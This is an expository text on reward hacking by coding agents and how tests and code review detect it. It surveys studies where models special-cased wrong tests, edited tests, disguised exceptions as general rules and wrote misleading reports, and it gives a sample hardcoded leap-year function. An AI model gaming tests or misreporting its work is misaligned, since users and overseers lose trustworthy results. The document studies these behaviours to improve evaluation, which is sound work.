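### Gaming or incomplete skill

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, but most of the gaps probably come from features that don't work together or programs that mishandle unusual cases. When they inspected the programs, they found these faults far more often than deliberate exploits like the lookup table, which were rare. They also say that the SQL program was not a deliberate hack.

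A gap can arise even if the programmer is honest and fairly competent. Suppose an agent fixes its program until every visible test passes, and each feature then also works in 90% of the situations that the visible tests don't cover. If a hidden test combines four features and their failures are independent, the program passes it with probability

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

The visible score is 100% and the hidden score is 66%, a gap of 34 points, even though nobody has tried to game the tests. Combining features makes a test harder, so we can expect some gap from any programmer who makes mistakes.

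The gap also shrank as models became more capable, which suggests that lack of skill explains much of it. Capable models could still pass the tests without solving the task, but this is less necessary when they can solve it.

Zhao and colleagues tried adding tests of combined features to the visible suite. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They conclude that the extra tests help an agent that can combine features but has no incentive to, and can backfire when the combinations are too difficult for it.

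These results are hard to interpret from the gap alone. Adding difficult tests to the visible suite can lower the visible score, which shrinks the gap even if the program is no better. The SQL task also has only 11 hidden tests, so a 26-point drop is about three tests.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision. Its developers tested it on more than 900 C programs that GCC's developers use to check their own compiler, and it passed them all. On the SpecBench task, which played no part in its development, it scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. It passed over 97% of the hidden tests that combined features in valid programs. Most of its failures were on invalid programs, which a C compiler should reject. For example, it accepted a program containing a `break` statement but no loop for it to leave.

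Zhao and colleagues also count this 14.5-point gap as reward hacking. But the suite the developers used checked only valid programs, and the compiler did well on those. A C programmer who relies on error messages would be annoyed, but the lack of tests for invalid programs would be a fair explanation.

A small gap can also be misleading. Some agents produced compilers that didn't work at all and had a gap of zero because they passed neither suite. The genuine compiler that scored 53% and 43% had a gap of 10 points, so it looks worse by this measure than the ones that didn't work. Users should compare hidden scores when choosing between programs, and someone has to read an agent's code to find out whether it cheated.

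### Tests that an honest program must fail

Zhong and colleagues avoid much of the ambiguity between gaming and incompetence by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. A correct program then fails, so an agent that passes must have violated the specification, and a lack of skill can't explain a pass.

Zhong and colleagues change the tests in two ways. A "one-off" change alters one expected answer. For example, a leap-year test might now expect "yes" for 1900. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected answer, so the two contradict each other. They applied both changes to 103 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They told the agents to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

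On the repository tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions. On the conflicting versions, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. All of these rates should have been zero. The rates were much lower on the short contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions. If anything, models cheated more on the tasks that were originally easier, perhaps because even cheating in a large codebase requires the agent to understand it.

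Some passes in the one-off results may be legitimate. Zhong and colleagues checked that the original programmer's fix failed each altered repository test, but OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found descriptions that left out details the tests required. If a description doesn't specify a value, an altered test can contradict the original fix without contradicting the description. The conflicting versions avoid this problem because they require two different outputs for the same input, which no legitimate solution can produce.

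Even a clear violation isn't always harmful. In one case, an altered test required two references to the same Python class to be different objects, which is impossible. Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed the test to require that they be the same object and explained why in a comment. This broke the instruction not to modify tests, but it also fixed a mistake. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) point out in *EvilGenie* that many of the violations Zhong and colleagues counted were arguably desirable repairs like this one.

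Models differed in how they cheated. On the conflicting repository tasks, more than 79% of the violations by Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder involved editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of edited tests, special cases, redefined comparisons and programs that remembered earlier calls. Making the test files read-only therefore reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 a good deal, but it did not stop methods that don't involve editing tests.

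Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate on impossible tasks to nearly zero. This isn't surprising, since an agent can't easily produce the wrong answer a test expects without knowing what that answer is. The result shows that hiding tests removes the opportunity to cheat, but it is little evidence of whether the agent would cheat if it could. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, possible tasks, probably in part because the tests contain details missing from the descriptions, such as the name of the function in the pylint task.

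The agent's instructions mattered even more in some settings. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a looser prompt and 1% with the strict one. On the repository tasks, it still cheated 54% of the time with a strict prompt, but the rate fell to 9% when Zhong and colleagues let it end the task by asking for human help. The same option reduced o3's rate from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

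### Model reviewers

Every pass on an impossible task should be a violation, so Zhong and colleagues used these passes to test reviewers. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to read the transcripts of successful attempts and flag cheating. The two models caught 86–89% of the violations on contest problems. On the repository tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%.

These detection rates are for reviewers who read transcripts, which gave them more information than the finished source alone. They also had more to read, and a transcript can contain the agent's excuses. In one task, the agent was supposed to replace two outdated setting names that Django used when connecting to a database, `db` and `passwd`, with `database` and `password`. The altered test expected the value under the outdated name to take precedence when both names were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote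 code that did this and justified it as "backward compatibility". The reviewer, Opus 4, accepted the explanation because the code supported both names, although preferring the outdated one contradicted the task.

Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had invented this excuse or misunderstood the task. Either way, a reviewer has to compare the code with the specification, not with the agent's account of it. Both reviewers are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

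The reviewers' false-alarm rate, or how often they flag honest programs, is harder to determine. They also flagged some attempts at the original tasks, which can be passed honestly. Zhong and colleagues checked a number of these attempts by hand and found that most were cheating, so the share flagged is only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

Asking an agent to review its own work for gaming has had mixed results. In earlier experiments included with *SpecBench*, agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. They could see how fast each program ran by itself, but not whether it made the training of a whole model any faster. In 78.5% of runs, only the visible speed improved. When the agents had to review their work after each new record, this fell to 59.1%. But on ten algorithm problems, the same kind of review increased the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. An honest attempt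 may also produce a program that is faster only by itself, so these rates, like the SpecBench gap, may include honest failures as well as gaming.

### Hidden tests compared with reading the code

EvilGenie comes closest to comparing tests with code review directly. Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They put most of each problem's tests in a file that the agents could open and edit, and held back a random 30%, up to ten per problem. They then ran the hidden tests and asked several models to judge each solution. The judges saw only the problem statement and the final source file, not the tests or the agent's transcript.

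Gabor and colleagues distinguish "heuristic solutions" from hardcoding, which covers special-cased programs and programs that read the answers from the test file. A heuristic solution has some structure but doesn't solve the general problem. For example, a program might try every possibility for small inputs and return 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right. Heuristic solutions are a kind of test-overfitting, though often less innocent than program C.

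Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous because their tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contained a mistake. The table gives the results for the other 145. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4, Codex used GPT-5 and Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Outcome | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 42.1% | 77.2% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 35.2% | 21.4% | 37.2% |
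| Hardcoded answers | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Heuristic solution | 20.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Modified tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test script | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Gemini seems to have deleted the test script to tidy up after its correct solutions had passed. Its solution was also correct the one time it modified the tests. Hardcoding was much more common on the nine ambiguous problems, where Codex did it four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini twice. When the test rejects an agent's valid answer, hardcoding may be the only way to pass.

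Across all 154 problems, 14 programs passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were reward hacks and three were heuristic solutions. The other four were honest attempts that each failed only one hidden test, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an edge case. Hidden tests detected cheating, but someone still had to read the programs to distinguish it from ordinary mistakes.

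Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every visible and hidden test without solving the general problem. The hidden tests were a random selection from the original suite, so if that suite hardly tested large inputs, the hidden tests probably didn't either. A separately written suite, like the combined-feature tests in SpecBench, might have caught these programs.

Reading the code looked very effective on the unambiguous problems. GPT-4.1 and the newer version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors on them. GPT-5 caught every confirmed hack but wrongly flagged one legitimate solution, apparently because it contained an adjustable parameter. Some older models made only one or two mistakes, although GPT-3.5 missed four hacks.

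But there were only 12 confirmed hacks among the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. The hardcoding rates in the table imply that only about four of them were on unambiguous problems, one by Codex and three by Claude Code. If a judge misses none of *n* cases, we can say with 95% confidence only that its true miss rate is no higher than

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a judge catches every hack in a sample, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 22% for 12 cases and 53% for four. A perfect score on so few programs is encouraging, but a judge that misses one hack in five could also achieve it.

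The number of missed hacks may also be too low, because Gabor and colleagues read 27 submissions in full, mainly those that a model judge or another automatic check had flagged. They looked at a few of the unflagged programs and assumed the rest were honest. A hack that got past every check would not appear among the 12, so it would not be counted as a miss for any judge. Gabor and colleagues think this is unlikely but don't rule it out.

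The judges did worse on the ambiguous problems. GPT-5 missed two hacks on a problem that had an incorrect test. The programs were written to fit that test, but GPT-5 couldn't see the tests, so the code may have looked like an honest mistake. A judge with access to both the code and the tests can notice when a strange line of code matches a strange test.

Code can also look like cheating when it isn't. In one case, the tests required an exact number of decimal places, which varied between answers without any rule. Claude's program calculated the right value, then compared it with a list of known results and printed the matching digits. GPT-5 flagged the list as a hack. Gabor and colleagues disagreed, because the program had calculated the value itself and used the list only for formatting.

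### Rates in late 2026

Most of the models in these studies are now old. Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar test on seven newer models in September and October 2026, reported in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a clear specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a function for recognizing palindromes was supposed to ignore case and punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

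The agents had to implement the function according to the specification and leave the test file alone. The instructions also said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts, and the prompts varied in how much pressure they applied and whether they mentioned a human auditor.

| Model | Cheated | By editing tests | By fitting its own code to the wrong test | Clearly explained the conflict |
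|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 9 | 69 | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 18 | 65 | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0 | 83 | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 0 | 103 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0 | 120 | 0 of 120 |

The two Claude models never cheated and reported the bad test in 238 of their 240 attempts. The other five models cheated 467 times, but edited the tests in only 27 of those cases. In the other 440, they changed their own code, either by adding a special case or by dropping part of the specification. Protecting the test files would therefore have prevented very little of the cheating.

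The final reports were often misleading. One task was to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the wrong test expected 100°C to be 210°F instead of 212°F. GPT-5.6 Sol added the wrong value and described it in its report as a "calibration expectation". Two model judges that read the code agreed that the special case was disguised as a general rule in 33% of the 467 cheating programs. These programs are harder for a reviewer to spot because they look more like program C than program B.

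However, the instructions were partly to blame, because they required agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests without specifying which mattered more. Ozer and Nti later added that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 attempts that followed, and in 279 of them the agent left the bad test failing and reported it. The high rates in the table therefore reflect how models resolve contradictory instructions more than whether they can follow the specification.

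Mentioning an auditor was less effective. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate fell from 97% to 75% and Kimi K3's from 95% to 43%, but the rates for the other three models that cheated hardly changed. Some of them generated more reasoning about being caught but still cheated. One Qwen agent edited the test and reasoned that a human auditor would understand why.

Other late-2026 figures are harder to compare. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misleading final reports on coding tasks is four times GPT-6 Astra's. But OpenAI chose those tasks to provoke dishonesty, and a misleading report isn't the same as a special-cased program. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model behind both is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

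*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when instructed not to. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. The zeros for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 come from a different set of tasks, so they don't prove that Anthropic has solved the problem.

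Training can also increase these rates. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that it could hack, and its hacking rate on the impossible contest problems rose from 3% to 38%.

### What more tests catch and what reading catches

More tests are good at catching a program that uses special cases in place of the real work, and the tester doesn't need to suspect cheating or understand the code. The lookup-table compiler fails on almost any new program, and program B fails on almost any new leap year. More tests are also the practical way to find features that don't work together. The reference version of the SQL database is 30,000 lines long, which would take a reviewer almost 38 working days at Depierre's guess of 800 lines a day, while a single query that combines the features can reveal the problem in a moment.

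But tests are much less useful when the program does the real work and then makes an exception. In a binary search task, where the function had to find a number in an ordered list, Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote a correct algorithm and added a line for the exact list and number in the wrong test. Here is the same trick for leap years:

```
def leap(year):
    if year == 1900: return True   # match existing spreadsheets
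    if year % 400 == 0: return True
    if year % 100 == 0: return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

This function returns the correct answer for every year except 1900. It will pass a hidden test for any other year, and a tester who picks years at random from 1801 to 2200 needs about 1,200 draws for a 95% chance of picking 1900. Someone who reads the code will see the exception in the first line.

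Reading the code is also the better way to find redefined comparisons. The function that returns an object equal to everything would pass any new test that uses `==`. A tester could catch it by writing `leap(1900) is False`, but would first have to think of this trick. A reader would immediately suspect a leap-year function that contains no arithmetic.

Reading the code caught the three heuristic solutions in EvilGenie after the hidden tests had missed them, but tests with a better range of large inputs could have caught them too. In a longer program, a reader might not notice that a method works only for small inputs, and testing it on a well-chosen large input would be more reliable.

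Running the program against a clean copy of the test files, as Ozer and Nti did, is enough to deal with altered tests, without more tests or a careful reading of the program. A reviewer who sees all of the agent's changes will also see the edited test, but may have to decide whether the edit sabotaged the test or repaired it.

The same difficulty arises with the exception for 1900, which would be right if the function had to agree with old Excel worksheets. An agent can write the comment about spreadsheets whether or not such worksheets exist, so the reviewer has to ask the person who wanted the function.

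## What source code shows that behavior does not

A reader can spot the exception for 1900 in the source, but running the function on 1900 also reveals it. In nearly all the cases so far, reading helped by showing something the right test would also have shown. To find out whether reading the source offers anything more, suppose the tester already knows what the program returns for every permitted input.

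A table with 400 rows can record whether a program counts each year from 1801 to 2200 as a leap year. Program A, which spells out the calendar rule, and program D, which uses remainders after division by 25 and 16, produce the same table.

### The function and the text

Two programs compute the same function if they return the same answer for every permitted input. A fact *π* is about the function, and not just about the text of one program, if any two programs *p* and *q* that compute the same function must agree on it:

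$$\bigl(\forall x \in D:\ p(x) = q(x)\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; \bigl(\pi(p) \Leftrightarrow \pi(q)\bigr)$$

A complete table of a program's inputs and outputs determines every fact about the function it computes, such as that it returns yes for 2000 or gives a wrong answer for one secret input. A tester who had this table wouldn't need to search the source for hidden exceptions. Programs with identical tables can still differ in their text, including their variable names, their comments, and whether a rule appears in one place or five.

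Suppose a user needs to identify leap years only from 1801 to 2200, and a model provides a list of all 97. The list is correct, so a reviewer could complain that it is tedious to check, but not that it gives wrong answers.

Most programs have too many inputs for a table that lists the output for each one, so reading the source may be the easiest way to learn a fact that the table would contain.

### Time and other resources

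A table of answers leaves out how long the program takes to produce them. Here is a short function for Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it:

```
def fib(n):
    if n < 2: return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

The function calls itself twice for most values of *n*, and repeats a great deal of work. If *F<sub>n</sub>* is the *n*th Fibonacci number, the total number of calls is

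$$2F_{n+1} - 1$$

A naive recursive Fibonacci function makes about 30 million calls for *n* = 35, which takes a few seconds. For *n* = 100 it makes about 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> calls, which would take 3.6 million years at ten million calls a second. A simple loop gets the same answer with about a hundred additions.

Running time can also leak secrets. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password and stops at the first wrong letter. An attacker who can time it precisely can find the letters one by one, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses. A version that always took the same time would accept and reject exactly the same passwords, but the attacker might need as many as 26<sup>8</sup> (about 209 billion) guesses.

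Running time, memory use and network traffic are behavior, because one can measure them by running the program, but ordinary unit tests seldom do. A reader of the code may notice the repeated calls in `fib` without waiting for it to finish.

### Changing the calendar

Programs A and D give the same answers, but a maintainer, who looks after a program and decides which changes to accept, would probably prefer program A. Suppose the users switch to the Revised Julian calendar, which some Orthodox churches use. Its century years are leap years only if dividing them by 900 leaves a remainder of 200 or 600. It first differs from the ordinary calendar in 2800.

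In program A, the programmer replaces the line about 400 with this one:

```
    if year % 900 in (200, 600): return True
```

Program D has no such line, so the programmer has to work out why 16 and 25 are there and then throw them away. A complete table of current answers can't show this difference, because the difference is in the work needed to change those answers.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, tested whether AI models write code that is easy to change. In one of their tasks, models had to extend a C++ function called `add` to four types of number, in three steps. C++ requires programmers to declare types, and 17 of the 23 model configurations wrote a separate definition for each:

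```
// Repeated definitions
int add(int x, int y) { return x + y; }
float add(float x, float y) { return x + y; }
double add(double x, double y) { return x + y; }
long long add(long long x, long long y) { return x + y; }

// One general definition
template <typename T> T add(T x, T y) { return x + y; }
```

Both versions pass all the tests. If the project later needs another type, such as `unsigned int`, somebody has to add a fifth definition to the repeated version, while the general one already works.

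The two versions return the same results for the four required types but not for every type. Given two `short` integers of 30,000, the repeated version converts them to `int` and returns 60,000. The general version typically returns −5,536, because its result is another `short`, which can't hold a number that large. So even the tidier version could give unexpected results if a maintainer uses it with another type without testing it.

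Zhu and colleagues built 21 tasks of this kind, each with hidden functional tests and a hidden automatic check of the program's structure. In another task, the agent had to let users type a filter such as "status=open, priority=3". The project already had code for interpreting and validating filters, and the structural check searched for signs that the agent had duplicated it. One sign was `std::stoi`, a standard C++ function that converts text to a number.

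Of the 483 results, 64 (13.3%) passed all functional tests but failed the structural check. About 175 passed both, so roughly 27% of the programs that passed the tests failed the structural check. On tasks about avoiding unnecessary dependencies between parts of a program, only 4.3% of attempts passed both.

These figures depend on Zhu and colleagues' ideas of good structure, which the agents had to infer from the project. A maintainer might not mind repetition across four one-line definitions. Searching for specific function names can also produce both false positives and false negatives, and Zhu and colleagues say they don't treat any single match as a judgment of maintainability.

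General-purpose measures have similar problems. Cyclomatic complexity, a common one, is roughly the number of decisions in a piece of code plus one, and lower is better. Program A has two `if` statements and scores 3, program D scores 2, and program B, the list of three years, gets the best score, 1. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) calls the number an indicator of structural complexity, not a validated measure of maintainability. It suggests measuring instead how often changes fail, how long modifications take after something breaks, and how much effort reviewers spend.

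Those are outcomes too, but they appear after the reviewer has to decide. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) finds that existing studies of AI-written code focus on short-term characteristics, so its long-term maintainability remains poorly understood. A reviewer who objects to program D is therefore predicting those outcomes, usually with little data.

### What maintainers rejected

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests. It recruited four active maintainers of Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 tasks.

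METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a model or a person had written each patch. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

METR used this 68% as a baseline for the models:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{share of tasks with an accepted patch}}{0.68}$$

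METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. It then adjusted the maintainers' acceptance rates upward, so a model whose patches they would accept on 34% of the tasks has an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points.

Together, the two differences imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would accept their patches on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The 68% baseline is quite uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and across that range the adjusted gap grows from about 16 points to 29.

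The maintainers' reasons for rejection fell into three main categories:

- **Core functionality:** the patch didn't fix the reported problem, or had bugs of its own.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damaged something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch was verbose, for example, or ignored the project's standards.

Rejections in the first two categories concern faulty behavior that the tests missed but better tests could in principle have caught, so the 24-point gap does not measure what source code shows beyond behavior. Only the code-quality rejections concern the code itself.

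The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was hardly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality rather than failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. A developer looking only at test scores would have missed most of the last two differences.

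METR also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but an even chance of having its code accepted only on tasks that take about eight minutes. These estimates are rough because the tasks didn't vary much in length.

The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so some of the variation may reflect individual standards. The maintainers also looked at some patches that had failed the tests, and would have accepted a patch for only one of 27 issues. Tests that reject correct programs, which OpenAI found in this benchmark, therefore probably explain little of the gap.

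The review could have been more realistic. Maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, although METR told them that the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as human programmers usually can. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests, which helped the models.

METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model was from late 2025, so the acceptance rates may be out of date. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, and the evidence was weaker still when it included only models that had been the best available at release.

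### What any version of the source gives away

A determined author might try to write a program so that its source was no more useful than permission to run it.

Obfuscation is rewriting a program to make it hard to understand without changing what it does. Canetti's *Program Obfuscation* shows two C programs that print the same prime numbers. One uses a pair of ordinary loops. The other names its variables with different numbers of underscores and puts almost everything into one long expression.

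Obfuscated code is unpleasant to read, but a patient reader or another program can usually untangle it. An ideal obfuscator would rewrite the source so that nobody could feasibly compute anything from it that they couldn't also feasibly compute by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. Cryptographers call this a "virtual black box".

In 2001, seven researchers proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The full version of their work, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), starts with a simple example. Choose two long random numbers, *α* and *β*, and keep them secret. Then write two programs, a vault *V* and a checker *K*:

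$$V(x) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } x = \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad K(P) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(\alpha) = \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The vault returns its secret only when somebody enters the right number. The checker takes another program as input, runs it on *α*, and checks whether the result is *β*.

Suppose the secrets are 128 bits long. A tester who had tried a billion numbers a second since the Big Bang would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of having found *α*. So the tester almost certainly sees only zeros and can't tell the vault from a program that always returns zero.

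Someone with the vault's source can immediately tell it apart from the program that always returns zero, however thoroughly the author has scrambled it. They give the source to the checker, which runs it on *α*, gets *β* and returns 1. For the program that always returns zero, the checker returns 0. Barak and colleagues then combine the vault and the checker into one program, with a switch that selects between them, so that anybody who has its source can run the checker on the vault.

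They also prove a stronger result, assuming, as most cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. For some programs, anyone can reconstruct the entire original source from any other program that computes the same function, but a tester who can only run the program can't feasibly learn even one particular bit of that source.

In this proof, the person with the source only needs to use it as an input, not understand it. They learn a fact about the function itself, since the checker returns 1 for every program that behaves like the vault. The complete table would therefore show this fact too, but nobody could build it.

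Barak and colleagues show that, for programs from a restricted collection, examining the source can feasibly settle a fact about a function that testing can't, again assuming that some functions are infeasible to reverse. This disproves a version of a natural guess inspired by Rice's theorem, that if testing can't feasibly settle such a fact, examining the source can't either.

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) proves that, for some functions, source code reveals more than running the program can, but it calls its counterexample "somewhat contrived". The counterexample pairs a program that returns a secret output for one secret input with a second program that checks whether a given program does this, and few people will ever ask a model for such a pair. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) points out that the functions in the proof are designed to reveal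 their internal state, which practical programs probably aren't. The theorem doesn't guarantee that source code reveals anything extra for a leap-year function or a refund policy, and it doesn't show how often a reviewer will find a bug.

Some simple functions can be hidden in the ideal way, including one that accepts a single secret input and rejects all others. Programmers do something similar when they store only a hash of a password, which nobody knows how to turn back into the password. If a program made an exception for such an input, a reader could tell from the comparison with the hash that an exception existed. But if the secret was long and random, neither the reader nor a tester could feasibly find the input that triggers it.

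### What obfuscation can remove

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. Take two programs *p* and *q* of the same size that compute the same function, and let *O* be an obfuscator that makes random choices as it rewrites them. Any reader *R* with a feasible amount of computing power must be almost equally likely to give the same verdict on both results:

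$$\bigl|\Pr[R(O(p)) = 1] - \Pr[R(O(q)) = 1]\bigr| \approx 0$$

If programs A and D were padded to the same size and obfuscated in this way, a reviewer couldn't tell which was which. The names, comments and choice of method would be gone for practical purposes, but the reviewer could still learn about the function by running the obfuscated program.

For a small set of inputs, a complete table of answers perfectly hides which program produced it. Replacing A or D with a list of its answers for 400 years gives the same list, so the list contains no trace of the original program. For larger sets, the table is far too long, and an obfuscator has to produce something shorter that hides the differences between the programs from any feasible analysis.

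This is consistent with the impossibility result. Indistinguishability obfuscation only has to hide the differences between programs that compute the same function. The vault and the program that always returns zero compute different functions, so it doesn't have to make them look alike.

Vitalik (2026) writes in *Obfuscation* that cryptographers now know how to build such an obfuscator under reasonable security assumptions, but that its running time is "literally galactic". In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, Vitalik (2026) says the mainstream methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A faster approach, diamond iO, depends on less tested assumptions and is still infeasible, so coding agents will not be submitting patches in this form soon.

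The theory of obfuscation concerns what a reader can extract from source code that somebody has deliberately made uninformative. Even if a model generated such code, a reviewer could refuse it and insist on ordinary, readable code.

Testing also works better when nobody is trying to defeat it. In an essay about the 2001 result, Barak imagines an addition function that comes with only a promise that it usually returns the right sum. If it passes many hours of testing with the inputs that normal users enter, it will probably fail them only rarely. But that testing offers little protection against an attacker, who will look for strange inputs the testers didn't predict.

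## Whether line labels computed from tests add information

Reading source code can reveal things that running the program doesn't. Developers who want feedback on every line of thousands of programs don't have enough readers, so many have a computer use tests to label each line as correct or incorrect. They call this "process supervision", the term researchers also use for human labels on mathematical steps, although nobody has compared the lines with the specification.

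### Completing an unfinished program

A computer can't run a test on half a function. In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) get around this by having a model finish it. They take a program that the model has written, cut it off after line *m*, and let the model write up to *K* new endings. If any of the resulting programs passes all the tests, line *m* gets the label +1, for correct:

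$$l_m = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } (y^{\le m}, c_k) \text{ passes all tests for some } k \le K \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *y*<sup>≤*m*</sup> is the first *m* lines of the program and *c<sub>k</sub>* is the *k*th new ending. Dai and colleagues set *K* to 20. The label describes all *m* lines together, and +1 means only that any mistakes in them aren't fatal.

Writing 20 endings for every line would be expensive, so they use a binary search to find the line where success stops:

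1. Cut the program at the middle of the range of lines still in question, and have the model write endings until one passes or all 20 fail.
2. If one passes, continue with the later half of the range. If all fail, continue with the earlier half.
3. When no lines remain in question, label the earliest line that failed, and every line after it, as incorrect. Label all the lines before it as correct.

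For a program of 100 lines, binary search takes at most seven cuts and 140 endings instead of 2,000. It works because the labels should change from correct to incorrect at most once. If the first 60 lines can become a passing program, so can the first 50, because lines 51 to 60 can start the new ending.

The model may still fail to find a working ending when one exists. If it finds one for a good beginning 5% of the time, all 20 attempts fail with probability 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. The search then labels the last line of that beginning and every later line as incorrect.

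Dai and colleagues ask whether the beginning of a program can be completed into a passing program "by any means". Taken literally, almost any beginning in Python would meet this test, because a model could follow a wrong function with a correct one of the same name, which would replace it. Lines are labeled "incorrect" only because models seldom write such endings, so the labels depend on the endings the model tends to write as well as on the tests.

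### Changing one line of a correct program

In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from a correct solution and label all its lines correct. To get incorrect lines, they have a second model rewrite one line at a time. This model either mutates the line, changing what it does, or refactors it, changing the wording while trying to preserve the effect. They then run the program with only that line changed and label the new line correct if the program passes every test.

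Changing `False` to `True` in the second line of program A, `if year % 100 == 0: return False`, makes the program treat 1900 as a leap year. The original four tests don't include 1900, and the function returns its answer for 2000 before reaching this line, so the altered program passes and the bad line gets the label "correct".

Ye and colleagues ran into this problem with MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with three tests each. Some faulty lines passed all three, so the team had a model write more tests, meant to cover every path through each solution.

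The method can also reject a reasonable line. Suppose the first line of program A becomes `if year % 400 == 0: result = True`. A correct function could begin this way, and a model could easily write a correct ending for it. But the rest of program A ignores `result` and returns no for 2000, so the line gets the label "incorrect".

### Labels for the leap-year programs

Program B is easier to label if its list takes up several lines:

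```
# Program B, written out
def leap(year):
    if year == 1996: return True
    if year == 2000: return True
    if year == 2024: return True
    return False
```

The table compares the labels from Dai and colleagues' method with those of a reader who knows the calendar and asks whether a correct function could begin with the code up to that line. The comparison assumes that the completing model has also learned the calendar rule and never redefines the function. The 400 years are 1801 to 2200.

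| Program | Line | Four tests | Tests on 400 years | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `if year % 400 == 0: return True` | correct | correct | correct |
| A | `if year % 100 == 0: return False` | correct | correct | correct |
| A | `return year % 4 == 0` | correct | correct | correct |
| B | each of the three `if` lines | correct | correct | correct |
| B | `return False` | correct | **incorrect** | **incorrect** |
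| C | `return year % 4 == 0` | correct | **incorrect** | **incorrect** |

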